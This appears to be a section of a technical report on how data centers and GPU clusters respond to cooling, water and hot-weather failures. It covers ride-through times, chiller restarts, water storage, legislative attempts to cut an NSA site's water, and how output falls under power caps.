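Most published measurements of cooling failures come from air-cooled halls, whose racks drew far less power than today's GPU racks. The table gives Kishor Khankari's results on how quickly such halls heat up at different cabinet loads and supply-air temperatures, as reported in Upsite Technologies' *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* (2014).

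| Heat per cabinet | Supply air | Time to 35 °C | Time to 46 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kW | 18 °C or 24 °C | over 5 min | over 5 min |
| 2.5 kW | 18 °C | 3 min 15 s | over 5 min |
| 2.5 kW | 24 °C | 1 min 15 s | over 5 min |
| 5 kW | 18 °C | 45 s | 2 min 5 s |
| 5 kW | 24 °C | 25 s | 1 min 20 s |
| 10–20 kW | – | 35–45 s | 65–80 s |

Higher density shortens the time, but other factors matter too. The cabinets at 10 to 20 kW reached 35 °C no sooner than some of those at 5 kW, and a room with 100 of the denser cabinets took just over three minutes to reach 46 °C. In the Upsite article, Ian Seaton suggests that the extra sheet metal in ducts and aisle enclosures absorbed some of the heat.

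In tests by Opengate Data Systems, cabinets with 5 kW of servers shut down automatically after 3 minutes 9 seconds, and those with 10 kW or more in under a minute, according to Mission Critical's *Study Examines Impact of Power Outages on Data Centers*. FMLink's *Report looks at impact of power outages on data centers* (2007) identifies the study's sponsor as Active Power, a maker of backup power systems, and the study also evaluated one of the company's emergency cooling products. Still, the 5 kW time is longer than Khankari's times to 46 °C, so it does not look artificially short.

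Warming took much longer in a test at Binghamton University, which Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues reported in 2018. They used 242 servers in 16 cabinets, drawing 88 kW in total, or 5.5 kW per cabinet. They enclosed the cold aisle, set the supply air to 15 °C and stopped the cooling unit's blower. Sensors at the front of the servers took 20 to 40 minutes to reach 27 °C, depending on the server model. The sensors on two of the three models never reached 32 °C during the test, and those on the third took 44 minutes.

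The blower had stopped, but the servers' own fans kept pulling cool air from under the floor and through the cooling unit, where the coils still held cold water. The room was also large for its load, at about 0.4 kW per square meter. When the researchers opened the aisle doors five minutes into a second test, the servers drew warm room air instead, and the front sensors reached 27 °C in 9 to 14 minutes. Rack density alone is therefore a poor predictor of how long a room can run without cooling.

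The estimate also depends on which sensors are used. In the enclosed aisle, the front sensors showed one Dell model reaching 27 °C after 40 minutes, while the sensors inside the servers showed it after 6 minutes. Hot air was recirculating inside those machines, and the processor temperatures supported the longer time. An earlier Binghamton experiment, *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis of Data Centers*, found instead that front sensors overstated the available time, by 70% according to Tradat and colleagues. Operators should therefore monitor chip temperatures, including in liquid-cooled halls.

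The Binghamton tests most relevant to liquid cooling used a rear-door heat exchanger, a water-cooled coil mounted on the back of a rack to cool the air leaving it. For *Transient Thermal Performance of Rear Door Heat Exchanger in Local Contained Environment* (2017), Nemati, Alissa and colleagues fitted one to a rack producing up to 15.9 kW of heat. In one test they shut off the chilled water supply but left the door's pump running, and in another they stopped the pump.

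With the water still circulating, the air leaving the door warmed by 1.3 to 1.7 °C per minute. It warmed by about 2.9 °C per minute with the pump off, because only the water trapped in the coil, about half of the total, could absorb heat. The supply water took 105 seconds to return to normal after the loss of chilled water, compared with 40 seconds after the pump failure, which had left cold water in the pipes. The room's air conditioning kept the servers' intake air cool throughout, so the experiment measured how the water and the door behaved, not how long the servers could survive.

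*Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure*, by Sundaralingam, Joshi and colleagues, reports data from two real chiller-pump failures in a group of ten racks with rear-door exchangers and capacities of up to 28 kW each. Nobody intervened during the first failure, so the researchers estimated the average temperature rise from the hall's heat capacity, assuming that no heat escaped. During the second, staff took steps to control the temperature, so the analysis also included heat leaving the hall. The two cases correspond to the formulas above for total and partial loss.

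The physics in these studies applies to liquid-cooled halls, but the times don't, because air, walls and cabinet metal absorbed much of the heat in the older rooms, while water absorbs most of it in a modern GPU hall. Lowering the supply temperature also adds more time in a liquid-cooled hall than in an air-cooled one. Dell research summarized by Upsite found that lowering the supply air from 25 °C to 18 °C added about 45 seconds at 1.6 kW per square meter but only 2 or 3 seconds at 4.8 kW. In the 10 MW hall with 50 tonnes of water, each degree of margin adds 21 seconds, so the same 7 °C reduction adds almost two and a half minutes.

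Keeping the fluid moving is equally valuable in both kinds of hall. In Dell's figures for 3.8 kW per square meter, putting the fans on the UPS extended ride-through time from ten seconds to five minutes.

### How long chillers take to restart

A brief electrical fault can stop cooling for much longer than the fault itself lasts. According to *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026), the motors that drive chiller compressors and cooling-tower fans typically connect directly to the grid, and protective devices disconnect them when the voltage drops.

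When the power returns, the chillers first check their controls, compressor, oil and water systems, and then have to cool the water again. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* (Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, 2013) gives a typical restart time of 10 to 15 minutes, or 4 to 5 minutes for quick-start models. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder worked for Schneider Electric, which sells data center equipment. They write that a 5-millisecond interruption can force a restart, and that the switch from generators back to the grid can cause another.

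Engineered Systems estimated a somewhat faster sequence from equipment tests, manufacturers' data and field experience:

| Time after the grid fails | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 s | The first generator supplies power |
| 30 s | Water and air are flowing again |
| 45 s | The chillers have power |
| 1 min 30 s | Warm water reaches the air-cooling units |
| 4 min 30 s | The standby chiller reaches full output |
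| 7 min 30 s | All chillers reach full output |
| 8 min 30 s | Water at its normal temperature reaches the hall |

A hall can keep running through a cooling failure if its ride-through time is longer than the restart. With a 10 K allowance, the 10 MW hall needs 172 tonnes of water to cover a 12-minute restart and 72 tonnes to cover a 5-minute one. The hall with 50 tonnes would exceed its limit in either case unless the operator reduced the load.

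Waiting too long can also make the restart harder. Wild describes failures in Sydney in which the returning water was so hot that it caused excess pressure in the chillers' evaporators, where the refrigerant absorbs heat from the water. The chillers shut down again within minutes of restarting. Chillers that exactly match the heat load can only stop the temperature from rising. Lin and colleagues point out that the hall needs extra capacity to remove the heat that has already built up.

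Dry coolers have only fans and pumps to restart, not compressors, but their controls take time to settle. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* describes a detailed simulation in which the water took up to seven minutes to return to its target temperature after a sudden change in the computers' load.

### Storage tanks and Continuous Cooling

A tank of chilled water can cool the room while the chillers restart. Lin and colleagues calculated the tank size needed for a room with 100 racks and a 12-minute restart. The room needed 4.9 cubic meters of storage at 4 kW per rack and 26.5 cubic meters at 12 kW per rack. Tripling the heat increased the storage more than fivefold because the racks, room and pipes absorbed about the same amount of heat in both cases. With quick-start chillers, the room needed 9.5 cubic meters at 12 kW per rack.

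The tank helps only if pumps can move its water. In the 4 kW room, the pumps and fans stayed off until the generators started a minute after the power failed, so storage did not reduce the first rise in temperature. After that, the stored water kept the room close to its limit until the chillers returned. Putting the pumps and fans on the UPS eliminated the first rise, and combining this with storage and a quick-start chiller kept the room within its 32 °C limit, compared with a peak of 41 °C without any of these measures.

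Chilled-water tanks respond almost immediately but take up a lot of space. According to Talib (2026), in *Rethinking thermal storage as a capacity tool*, ice stores about 3.5 times as much cooling in the same volume but takes 12 to 15 minutes to deliver water at the intended temperature. Talib rules out ice as the only backup because many halls would overheat before it could help. Talib also warns that halls with warmer facility water may need larger tanks, because the stored water can warm up less before it is too hot to use. If the stored water for the 10 MW hall could warm by only 5 K instead of 10 K, the hall would need 344 tonnes of water to cover a 12-minute restart.

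Intel's *Thermal Storage System Provides Emergency Data Center Cooling* (2010) describes a low-cost storage system that kept one of the company's high-density data centers cool during a real power outage. In Cundall's model of a liquid-cooled hall, storage helped more than any other measure, and the water reaching the CDUs stayed within limits throughout. Wild reports that the model's storage temperatures matched those from a live power-loss test in October 2025 to within 0.2 °C. Cundall sells this kind of modeling, but the comparison with a live test makes its results more credible.

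Some sites aim to have no gap in cooling. Tier IV, the highest of Uptime Institute's four data center tiers, includes "Continuous Cooling for critical IT and UPS systems" (Uptime Institute, 2020). Cooling must continue while the plant switches from the grid to generators, and operators can use storage tanks and UPS power for pumps and fans to keep it running. Tier IV sites must also respond automatically to any single equipment failure and still have enough capacity for the full load.

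A grid failure alone should therefore not overheat a cluster at a Tier IV site. A longer loss of all heat rejection could still overheat it, because a tank sized for a 12-minute restart holds only about 12 minutes of cooling at full load. Operators of air-cooled halls could often manage without such measures, but ASHRAE expects that much of the backup cooling in existing buildings will not prevent failures in liquid-cooled equipment.

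### Equipment that still needs cool air

A liquid-cooled cluster can stop because its air-cooled parts overheat. In NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack, liquid cools the processors and the switch chips that connect them. According to Lenovo, air cools the optical modules that send data over fiber, the storage drives and the power distribution boards. If the optical modules fail, the GPUs can lose contact with other racks and stop useful work on a shared training job, even though their own cooling is working.

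The rest of the cluster often also depends on air cooling. Uptime Institute's *HPC supercomputing and traditional enterprise IT facilities operate very differently* describes supercomputer halls where air-cooled servers, storage systems and network switches sit in ordinary racks beside the main machines, and the cluster cannot function without them. These racks rarely approach 20 kW, and the older room-heating studies apply to them directly. By Khankari's figures, a room full of 5 kW racks could pass 35 °C in under a minute.

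GB200 racks release about 13% of their heat into the air, so a 10 MW hall puts about 1.3 MW into the room. If the hall has 1,000 square meters of floor and a 5-meter ceiling, it holds about 6 tonnes of air. If the air handlers stopped, the racks would warm that air by 10 K in about 47 seconds. Metal, walls and floors would slow the warming by absorbing some of the heat, but the room could still become too hot before the 50 tonnes of water did.

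Air temperature can also limit how long the hall runs, even while every fan and pump is working. If the air handlers and the CDUs share a facility loop, the air entering the servers cannot be cooler than the water. At a water temperature of 35 °C, the GPUs would still receive coolant below their 45 °C limit, but the air would be above the 32 °C that ASHRAE allows for its A1 class of servers. If the hall normally runs its water at 20 °C, the water can warm by 21 K before the GPU coolant reaches its limit, but by at most 12 K before the air reaches the limit for air-cooled equipment. With 50 tonnes of water, this takes about 7 minutes for the GPUs and about 4 minutes for the air-cooled equipment.

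ASHRAE wants researchers to model this problem for servers that send 50%, 75% or 90% of their heat into liquid. They would compare the loss of liquid cooling, of air cooling and of both.

The fanless Vera Rubin racks remove much of this weakness, and NVIDIA says the room around them can be as warm as a summer day. Operators still have to check the cluster's storage racks, network switches and ordinary servers, which may need cooler air than the GPU racks.

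## Checking how far a site depends on outside water and the weather

A loss of mains water stops a data center only if the site gets rid of its heat by evaporating water. Even then, the computers usually keep running until the stored water runs out, which can take hours. Hot weather can affect any site, because outdoor cooling equipment removes less heat as the air gets warmer, and chillers switch off above a set limit. An operator or planner should therefore first check what kind of cooling equipment is outside the building.

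### What happens when the mains water fails

In an evaporative cooling tower, fans blow air through falling warm water, and the part that evaporates carries the heat away. The tower may cool the facility loop through a heat exchanger or, as NVIDIA describes, take heat from water-cooled chillers. In both cases, it uses water for as long as the computers run. If the mains fail, the tower draws on its own basin and any storage tank. Once both are empty, heat rejection stops and only the water in the hall's loops is left to absorb heat. In a 10 MW hall with 50 tonnes of water in its loops, this lasts about 3.5 minutes.

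Air-cooled chillers release heat by using fans to move outdoor air over coils. The water in their loops circulates without evaporating, so losing mains water has no immediate effect on cooling. However, staff can no longer refill a loop after a leak, and the fire sprinklers may lose their supply.

A water mains failure has equally little effect on warm-water sites with dry coolers. The exceptions are dry coolers and air-cooled chillers that spray water into the incoming air on hot days to cool it. If the water fails during a heat wave, they lose this extra cooling when they most need it.

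*Water Main Breaks* (Miller, 2011) describes how a broken main stopped half of the air-conditioning units at Peer 1, a hosting company in San Antonio, on August 7, 2011. Temperatures rose slowly while staff brought in temporary units and prepared to turn servers off. The utility restored the water supply within 45 minutes, and Miller reports no shutdown.

A break at the University of Illinois had worse effects. It disrupted the chilled water that many engineering buildings shared. Early on a Sunday, servers in two data centers in one of those buildings shut down from the heat. Cooling returned that afternoon, but one group of machines stayed down until Monday.

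Water supplies can also fail during hot weather. In San Antonio, the clay soil shrank as it dried in the summer heat, twisting the water mains until weak ones burst. Hale (2026) reports in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* that rising temperatures, heat waves, drought and water stress threaten more than half of the world's data center capacity.

### How long stored water lasts

Evaporating a kilogram of water at about 30 °C takes 2.43 million joules, a quantity known as the latent heat. The rate of evaporation is the heat load divided by the latent heat:

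10,000,000 / 2,430,000 = 4.1 kg per second, or about 15 tonnes an hour

A cooling tower that serves water-cooled chillers must also remove the heat from their compressors. If the compressors use 1 MW of electricity for every 6 MW of heat they move, a tower serving a 10 MW heat load rejects 11.7 MW and evaporates about 17 tonnes of water an hour.

A cooling tower loses water in four ways, according to the US Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10*. These include evaporation and drift, which is the small amount that leaves as mist. Operators also regularly drain some of the water, because evaporation leaves minerals behind that would otherwise build up. If they let the minerals reach four times their concentration in the mains water, they drain a third as much water as evaporates. For 10 MW of heat, draining adds 5 tonnes an hour to the 15 that evaporate, for a total of 20. In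 an emergency, staff can stop draining for some hours and let the minerals build up.

The table shows how long different amounts of usable water last at a 10 MW site. The last column assumes that the operator pauses every job, leaving a quarter of the heat, and stops draining.

| Usable stored water | Full load, with draining | Full load, no draining | All jobs paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 30 min | 40 min | 2 h 40 min |
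| 60 tonnes | 3 h | 4 h | 16 h |
| 180 tonnes | 9 h | 12 h | 48 h |
| 500 tonnes | 25 h | 33 h | 5.5 days |

A kilogram of water absorbs about 58 times as much heat by evaporating as by warming 10 K. The 500 tonnes that last 33 hours as make-up water would therefore absorb the hall's heat for only 35 minutes if they warmed by 10 K in a closed loop.

NVIDIA estimates that conventional tower-cooled sites use roughly 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt per year, or about 11 tonnes an hour for 10 MW. This is lower than the calculated 15 tonnes, probably because it is an annual average. Sites don't run at full load all year, and in cold weather some of the heat warms the air directly without evaporating any water. An emergency estimate should use the higher figure.

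To meet Uptime Institute's Tier standard, some sites must store make-up water for evaporative cooling. Uptime updated the standard in 2018, partly to clarify this requirement. Engineers usually quote it as 12 hours of stored water at full load, the same as for generator fuel. At 10 MW, this is 180 tonnes for evaporation alone, or 240 tonnes including water drained from the system. A planner should confirm the figure in the edition that applied when the site was certified. The standard binds only operators who seek certification, so the planner should also measure the actual tank.

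A cluster with 12 hours of stored water can keep running for about that long after the water main fails, which gives the operator time to repair the main, pause jobs or bring in water by road. At 10 MW, a tanker carrying 25 tonnes would need to arrive every hour and 40 minutes to replace the water lost to evaporation.

### Why a sealed rack loop doesn't settle the question

Liquid-cooled data centers, which companies often describe as "closed loop", may still use outside water because the facility loop can release heat through an evaporative tower. NVIDIA writes that operators fill the loop once and run it for the life of the facility, which is true of the rack loop. A site built to Supermicro's blueprint, which has 5 MW of cooling towers, would use several tonnes of water an hour even if its rack loop lost none.

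NVIDIA's claim of "zero water consumption" applies to its reference design with dry coolers. A planner who reads a similar claim about another site should ask whether it covers the whole site or only the racks, and whether it holds on hot days.

Water records can help show how much a site depends on outside water. The US Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* explains that the water use of data centers with cooling towers depends directly on their heat load. It recommends tracking water usage effectiveness, which is the site's yearly water use divided by the electricity its computers use in that year. Evaporating 15 tonnes of water an hour to cool 10 MW of computers gives 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. A site with a figure close to 1.5 depends heavily on evaporation.

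A low annual figure is harder to interpret, because a site that sprays water on its coolers for only 100 hours a year could still depend on that water during a heat wave. Daily or hourly records from the hottest week would show whether it does.

Regulators are starting to collect such records. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments* (2026) require operators of certain large data centers to report their water use before construction and every year afterwards. The governor signed the bill on March 23, 2026.

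### How hot weather reduces cooling

In 2020 training slides, Uptime Institute grouped a hot day with the loss of utility power, water or gas. A hot day affects the three designs differently.

Under load, a dry cooler leaves the water several degrees warmer than the outdoor air. Suppose a site's dry coolers supply water 8 K warmer than the air at full load. Coolant at 45 °C needs facility water 4 K cooler, at 41 °C or below, so the coolers can carry the full load until the air reaches 33 °C. Above that temperature, the share they can carry is roughly:

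share of full load = (41 − outdoor temperature) / 8

The coolers can carry half the heat load at 37 °C and a quarter at 39 °C. A quarter is about as much heat as a fully paused cluster produces. The air at the coolers may also be several degrees warmer than forecast, because each unit blows out hot air that its neighbors can draw in.

Chillers lose capacity gradually as the outdoor air gets hotter, but can then stop abruptly. A chiller's compressor squeezes refrigerant until it is hot enough to release its heat outdoors. Hotter air requires a higher pressure, so the compressor uses more electricity and moves less heat. A typical air-cooled chiller loses roughly 1% of its capacity for each extra degree. If the pressure gets too high, a safety switch stops the compressor, and on many machines someone has to reset the switch by hand.

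One such trip can lead to others, because the remaining chillers take on more heat and their pressure rises too. Spare chillers offer limited protection because they stand in the same hot air and have the same limit. The London failures of July 2022, during a record heat wave, are the best-known case of cooling failing in extreme heat.

Designers choose equipment for a maximum outdoor temperature, usually based on local weather records. The plant should carry its full load up to this design temperature. In hotter weather, an operator may still keep the hall running by reducing the load, because a chiller that moves less heat runs at a lower pressure. A planner should compare the design temperature with recent local extremes, since older plants may predate the hottest years on record.

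Evaporative towers work better than dry coolers in hot, dry weather. They can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that air can reach when water evaporates into it. Air at 40 °C and 20% relative humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of only about 23 °C, so a tower could supply much cooler water than a dry cooler could on the same day. The advantage shrinks in humid air. Towers in a hot, dry region therefore keep working in heat that would be too high for dry coolers, as long as they have enough water.

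### Whether 45 °C coolant makes chillers unnecessary

On January 5, 2026, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang told the CES trade show that with coolant at 45 °C, "no water chillers are necessary for data centers". The next day, shares in the cooling manufacturer Johnson Controls fell 7.5% and Trane Technologies' fell 5.3%, according to Reuters' *Data center cooling-related stocks drop after Nvidia CEO Huang's comments* (2026). But Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* reports that Huang said in the same speech that the previous generation already took water at the same temperature as Vera Rubin, which uses twice the power.

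NVIDIA's engineers make the narrower claim mentioned earlier, that some places might need chillers for about 1% of the year, or 88 hours. NVIDIA acknowledges that a site in Phoenix faces very different conditions from one in the Scottish Highlands. With the dry coolers in the example above, the 1% figure holds wherever the air is warmer than 33 °C for no more than 88 hours a year, which includes most of northern Europe. Phoenix passes 38 °C on about 100 days in a typical year, so the same coolers would be inadequate there for far more than 88 hours.

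Others in the industry doubted the broader claim. Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026) argued that data centers still need them, and Haddon's *What does NVIDIA Rubin really mean for data centre cooling?* reported similar doubts from data center engineers and cooling vendors. One reason to keep chillers is that some of the cluster's equipment is air-cooled. Another is that the building will probably outlast its first GPUs, and later chips may need coolant in ASHRAE's cooler classes.

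Warmer coolant makes a site less dependent on chillers, but leaves less margin if all heat rejection stops. The table assumes the same dry coolers, the 10 MW hall with 50 tonnes of water, and chips that throttle when the coolant reaches 62 °C.

| Coolant temperature | Hottest air in which dry coolers carry the full load | Margin before throttling | Time to throttling if all heat rejection stops |
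|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 8 °C | 42 K | 15 min |
| 30 °C | 18 °C | 32 K | 11 min |
| 40 °C | 28 °C | 22 K | 8 min |
| 45 °C | 33 °C | 17 K | 6 min |

Turning off the chillers usually won't halt a cluster that uses warm-water cooling. At a site that runs on dry coolers alone for 99% of the year, the chillers are usually off already.

Even a site that normally chills its coolant to 20 °C might keep running without its chillers if it has enough dry coolers on the same loop. On a 20 °C day, the coolant would settle at about 32 °C, well within the rating of the GPU racks. The air-cooled equipment might overheat first. If the site has no dry coolers or other way to reject heat without its chillers, turning the chillers off stops all heat rejection, and the times in the last column apply.

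Hot weather alone may not stop the GPUs either. On a 40 °C day with no chillers, the coolant would settle at about 52 °C, 7 K above its rating. A 1,200 W GPU with the cold plate described earlier would then run at about 68 °C, 10 K below the assumed throttling point. A Vera Rubin GPU draws more power and would run hotter. The operator or the rack's protection system might still shut the machines down because the coolant is over its limit, so a planner needs to know the shutdown settings as well as the chips' limits.

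### Attempts to cut off a data center's water by law

Legislators in at least two US states have tried to deny water to computers they objected to, in protest against surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). Neither attempt became law.

In 2014, Utah state representative Marc Roberts introduced H.B. 161, aimed at the NSA's data center in Bluffdale. The Salt Lake Tribune (2014) put the center's expected water use at more than 1 million gallons a day once fully operational. That is about 160 tonnes an hour, enough to remove roughly 100 MW of heat by evaporation.

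The bill would have barred local governments from giving "material support or assistance in any form" to a federal surveillance agency, according to UtahPolicy's *Bill Would Nix Tax Breaks for Utah NSA Facility*. *HB161* (2014), by the Libertas Institute, a Utah group that supported the bill, adds that local governments that broke the ban would have lost their state funds and that any citizen could have sued to enforce the ban.

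The bill's breadth created a financial risk for Utah. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2014) found little effect on the state budget if the ban applied only to the NSA. If it also covered other federal agencies, the state could have lost $484.5 million in federal funds in the 2014 fiscal year and $1.85 billion a year after that.

The bill never reached a vote of the full House. The Revenue and Taxation Committee sent it back for further study on March 7, 2014 (Utah House of Representatives, *Notice of Bill Returned to Rules Committee*, 2014). The committee vote was 11 to 1 with four members absent, and the bill died on March 13 (LegiScan, *Votes*, 2014).

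Roberts presented a similar bill to another committee later that year, and its members asked for clearer wording. In January 2015 Roberts introduced it again as H.B. 150, which FOX 13's *A bill that shuts off the NSA Data Center's water is back* (2015) described as a way to cut off both water and power. That bill failed too, according to the Utah League of Cities and Towns' *2015 General Legislative Session Wrap Up* (2015).

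Even if Utah had passed the law, the water would have kept flowing for some time. Bluffdale had borrowed $3.5 million to build water lines to the site, and The Salt Lake Tribune reported that Roberts's later version of the bill, in 2014, would have let the city's existing agreements with the data center run until they expired. A law like this might make a site harder to operate in the long run, but it would not help in an emergency.

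Maryland's bill could have taken effect much faster. Eight Republican delegates introduced the Maryland General Assembly's *Fourth Amendment Protection Act* (2014) in February as an emergency measure that would apply from the day it became law, with no exception for existing contracts. The Hill's *Maryland lawmakers look to cut off NSA's water, power* reported that it would end state services to the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade. The bill doesn't mention water or power, but it bans "material support, participation, or assistance" by state and local bodies and by companies that provide services on their behalf. The House Judiciary Committee voted on March 13, 2014, to give it an unfavorable report, according to the Maryland General Assembly.

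## Telling a slowdown from a halt

A cluster that loses part of its cooling has to give off less heat, but it doesn't have to stop computing. The operator can run the chips at lower power, or switch off some racks and keep the rest running. How much the cluster can still do depends on how the operator reduces the heat and on the kind of work. One failed server can stop a large training job, whereas a service that answers requests on hundreds of separate servers loses only that server's share of its capacity.

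### Output under a power cap

Operators can cap a GPU's power at a set number of watts. The chip stays under the cap by lowering its clock speed, as it does when it gets too hot, so experiments with power caps give a fair idea of how much partly cooled chips can still do.

Output usually falls less than power. A chip needs less voltage at a lower clock speed, and much of its power is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If both fall by 10%, that part of the power falls by 27%. Many AI jobs also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and a power cap on NVIDIA's H200 slows the computing cores but hardly affects the memory.

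The H200 finding comes from Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*. They trained language models on 8 to 32 GPUs in 131 runs, with power caps between 200 W and the chip's maximum of 700 W. For each job, they divided the percentage cut in GPU power by the percentage loss of output and averaged this ratio over the caps. The averages ranged from 1.10 to 2.67. At a ratio of 2, a 20% power cut reduces output by 10%.

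The average ratio is too high for deep power cuts. When Colangelo and colleagues left out the 300 W and 400 W caps, which are close to half power, the ratio rose for all but one of the 8-GPU jobs, so it must be lower at those caps. The table gives estimates of the ratio at those caps, calculated from the two averages. Dense models use all their parameters for every word, while mixture-of-experts (MoE) models use only some of them. Pretraining builds a model from scratch, and fine-tuning adjusts a finished one.

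| Kind of training | Median ratio over all caps | Estimated ratio at 300–400 W | Output left at half GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 1.27 | 1.06 | 53% |
| MoE pretraining | 1.43 | 1.29 | 61% |
| MoE fine-tuning | 2.10 | 1.62 | 69% |

*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the last few hundred watts add little performance. In a test of pure calculation on the H100 and H200, each 100 W step between 500 W and 700 W added only about 10%. Capped at 200 W, the H200 ran an image-recognition model much more slowly. In a memory-heavy test it drew about 250 W despite the 200 W cap, so very low caps may not reduce heat as much as expected.

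Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, can tolerate a moderate power cap with little slowdown. In *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested the newer B200, using separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers. On one mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, their most energy-saving setting cut GPU power by about 30% and made the average request take 7% to 9% longer. Because they kept the number of requests in progress constant, this means 6% to 8% fewer answers per hour. NVIDIA's own power-saving profile cut power by about 12% and lengthened requests by 3%. On a dense model, the benefit of Kim and colleagues' method was only about a fifth as large. They work for a company that has a commercial version of the controller.

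Performance can drop sharply below a certain power cap. In the same study, the GPUs generating answers ran at full speed down to about 430 W but 36% slower at 350 W. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper drop on two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. A model solving mathematics problems generated about 48 tokens (word fragments) per second at any cap from 400 W to 600 W, but ran 3.1 times slower at 300 W.

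### A cluster that loses half its cooling

Suppose a 10 MW cluster of GB200 racks loses half its cooling for several days. To keep running, it has to cut its heat output to 5 MW.

Capping every GPU at half power would not be enough to halve the heat, because processors, memory, network cards, fans and power converters also produce heat. Luo and colleagues found that these parts drew 41% to 45% of the power in their server, and that capping the GPUs changed this draw only modestly. The share is smaller in a GB200 rack, where the 72 GPUs, at 1,200 W each, draw 86 kW of the rack's 132 kW and everything else draws 46 kW. If those 46 kW stay constant, halving the rack's heat to 66 kW leaves only 20 kW for the GPUs, or about 280 W each.

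That is less than a quarter of their normal power. In the H200 experiments, the chip already performed badly at the lowest cap, 29% of the maximum. A GB200 might do better or might barely compute at all, but it is very unlikely to reach half its normal output.

Switching off half the racks removes all their heat and lets the others run at full speed, which keeps 50% of the output if the work can be divided between racks. The racks have to be fully off. If the operator pauses their jobs instead and the idle racks still draw 20% to 25% of full power, the remaining cooling can support only 33% to 38% of the racks at full speed.

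For some work, switching off fewer racks and capping the rest moderately is better. Cutting GPU power by 30% lowers a rack's draw from 132 kW to 106 kW, so 62% of the racks can stay on. If each produces 92% of its normal output, as in the MoE inference test, the cluster keeps 57% of its normal output. For dense training, at the median ratio of 1.27, each rack produces 76% and the cluster keeps about 48%.

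| Response to losing half the cooling | Output left |
|---|---|
| Cap every GPU until the total heat halves | probably far below 50% |
| Pause some racks but leave them switched on | 33–38% |
| Switch off half the racks | 50% |
| Switch off 38% of racks, cap the rest (dense training) | 48% |
| Switch off 38% of racks, cap the rest (MoE inference) | 57% |

These estimates assume that the remaining cooling can reach whichever racks stay on. If the failure affects one of two separate facility loops, the operator has to switch off the racks on that loop and has no reason to cap the others.

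### Why training stops when inference continues

Most large training jobs are synchronous, meaning their GPUs work in step. If one GPU fails, the whole job stops, and staff or software restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Higher midday temperatures alone caused only a slowdown, changing the training speed by 1% to 2%.

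*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), gives a newer Meta record of a job on about 32,000 GPUs. The cooling system caused two of the job's 678 unexpected interruptions, and useful training took up 95% to 97% of the time. Cooling therefore causes few routine interruptions, but a cooling failure that shuts down even one server would stop a job of this kind.

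Restarting a failed training run can take hours. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs in 63 servers that trained a model in late 2025. On average, a failed run lost 0.98 hours of work done since its last checkpoint, and a restarted run took 33 minutes to load its data. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when staff did. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours.

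The main job needed 60 servers, so the cluster had only three spares. If a cooling failure had disabled four servers, the job could not have restarted at its normal size. The operator would have had to repair a server or reconfigure the job to use fewer. The training method allows this reconfiguration, but it takes preparation.

One slow GPU also delays every other GPU in a synchronous job. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59% of large jobs had at least one slow machine and finished 35% later on average. If a failed CDU makes a few racks throttle, the whole job slows to their speed. An operator who caps a training job should therefore usually cap all its GPUs equally.

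Larger jobs fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs, each with a network link that fails once in five years on average, so a link fails somewhere in the cluster about every 26 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure of some kind every 18 minutes at that scale. Recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes of every 18, or 44%, for useful training.

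Dividing the GPUs into groups of several thousand makes training less fragile. Each group trains its own copy of the model and regularly exchanges results with the others. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the other groups continue. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80%.

Meta keeps each group within one building or part of a building. If cooling failed in one building, groups elsewhere could in principle keep training. That would be harder to handle than a single failed GPU, because the job might lose several groups at once. Still, a planner can no longer assume that overheating one building will stop a training job that spans several.

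Inference has long been less fragile. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (Abera and Chen, 2026) notes that most openly available models fit on the GPUs of one server. Kim and colleagues ran a model with 480 billion parameters on eight GPUs. An operator can therefore put a copy on every server and send each request to any server that is free. If a third of the servers overheat, the service loses about a third of its capacity.

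Some inference systems are more vulnerable than this. If one copy of a model occupies a whole rack, losing a single GPU may disable that copy. All the copies may also depend on the same network switches or storage, which often need cool air. If the copies don't share such a dependency, the service gets slower or turns some users away, but the model keeps running.

A stopped training job is weak evidence that the cluster has halted, because the surviving servers could load the last checkpoint and run the model for inference.

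### How load shedding buys time

Operators shed load in real failures, as Google did in London in July 2022. If all heat rejection has stopped, this only buys time, and the amount depends on how soon they act:

total time = delay + (full-load time − delay) / share of load left

The table applies this to the 10 MW hall with 50 tonnes of water, which would use up a 10 K margin in 3.5 minutes at full load.

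| Delay before cutting the load | Total time if cut to half | Total time if cut to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 min | 14 min |
| 1 min | 6 min | 11 min |
| 2 min | 5 min | 8 min |
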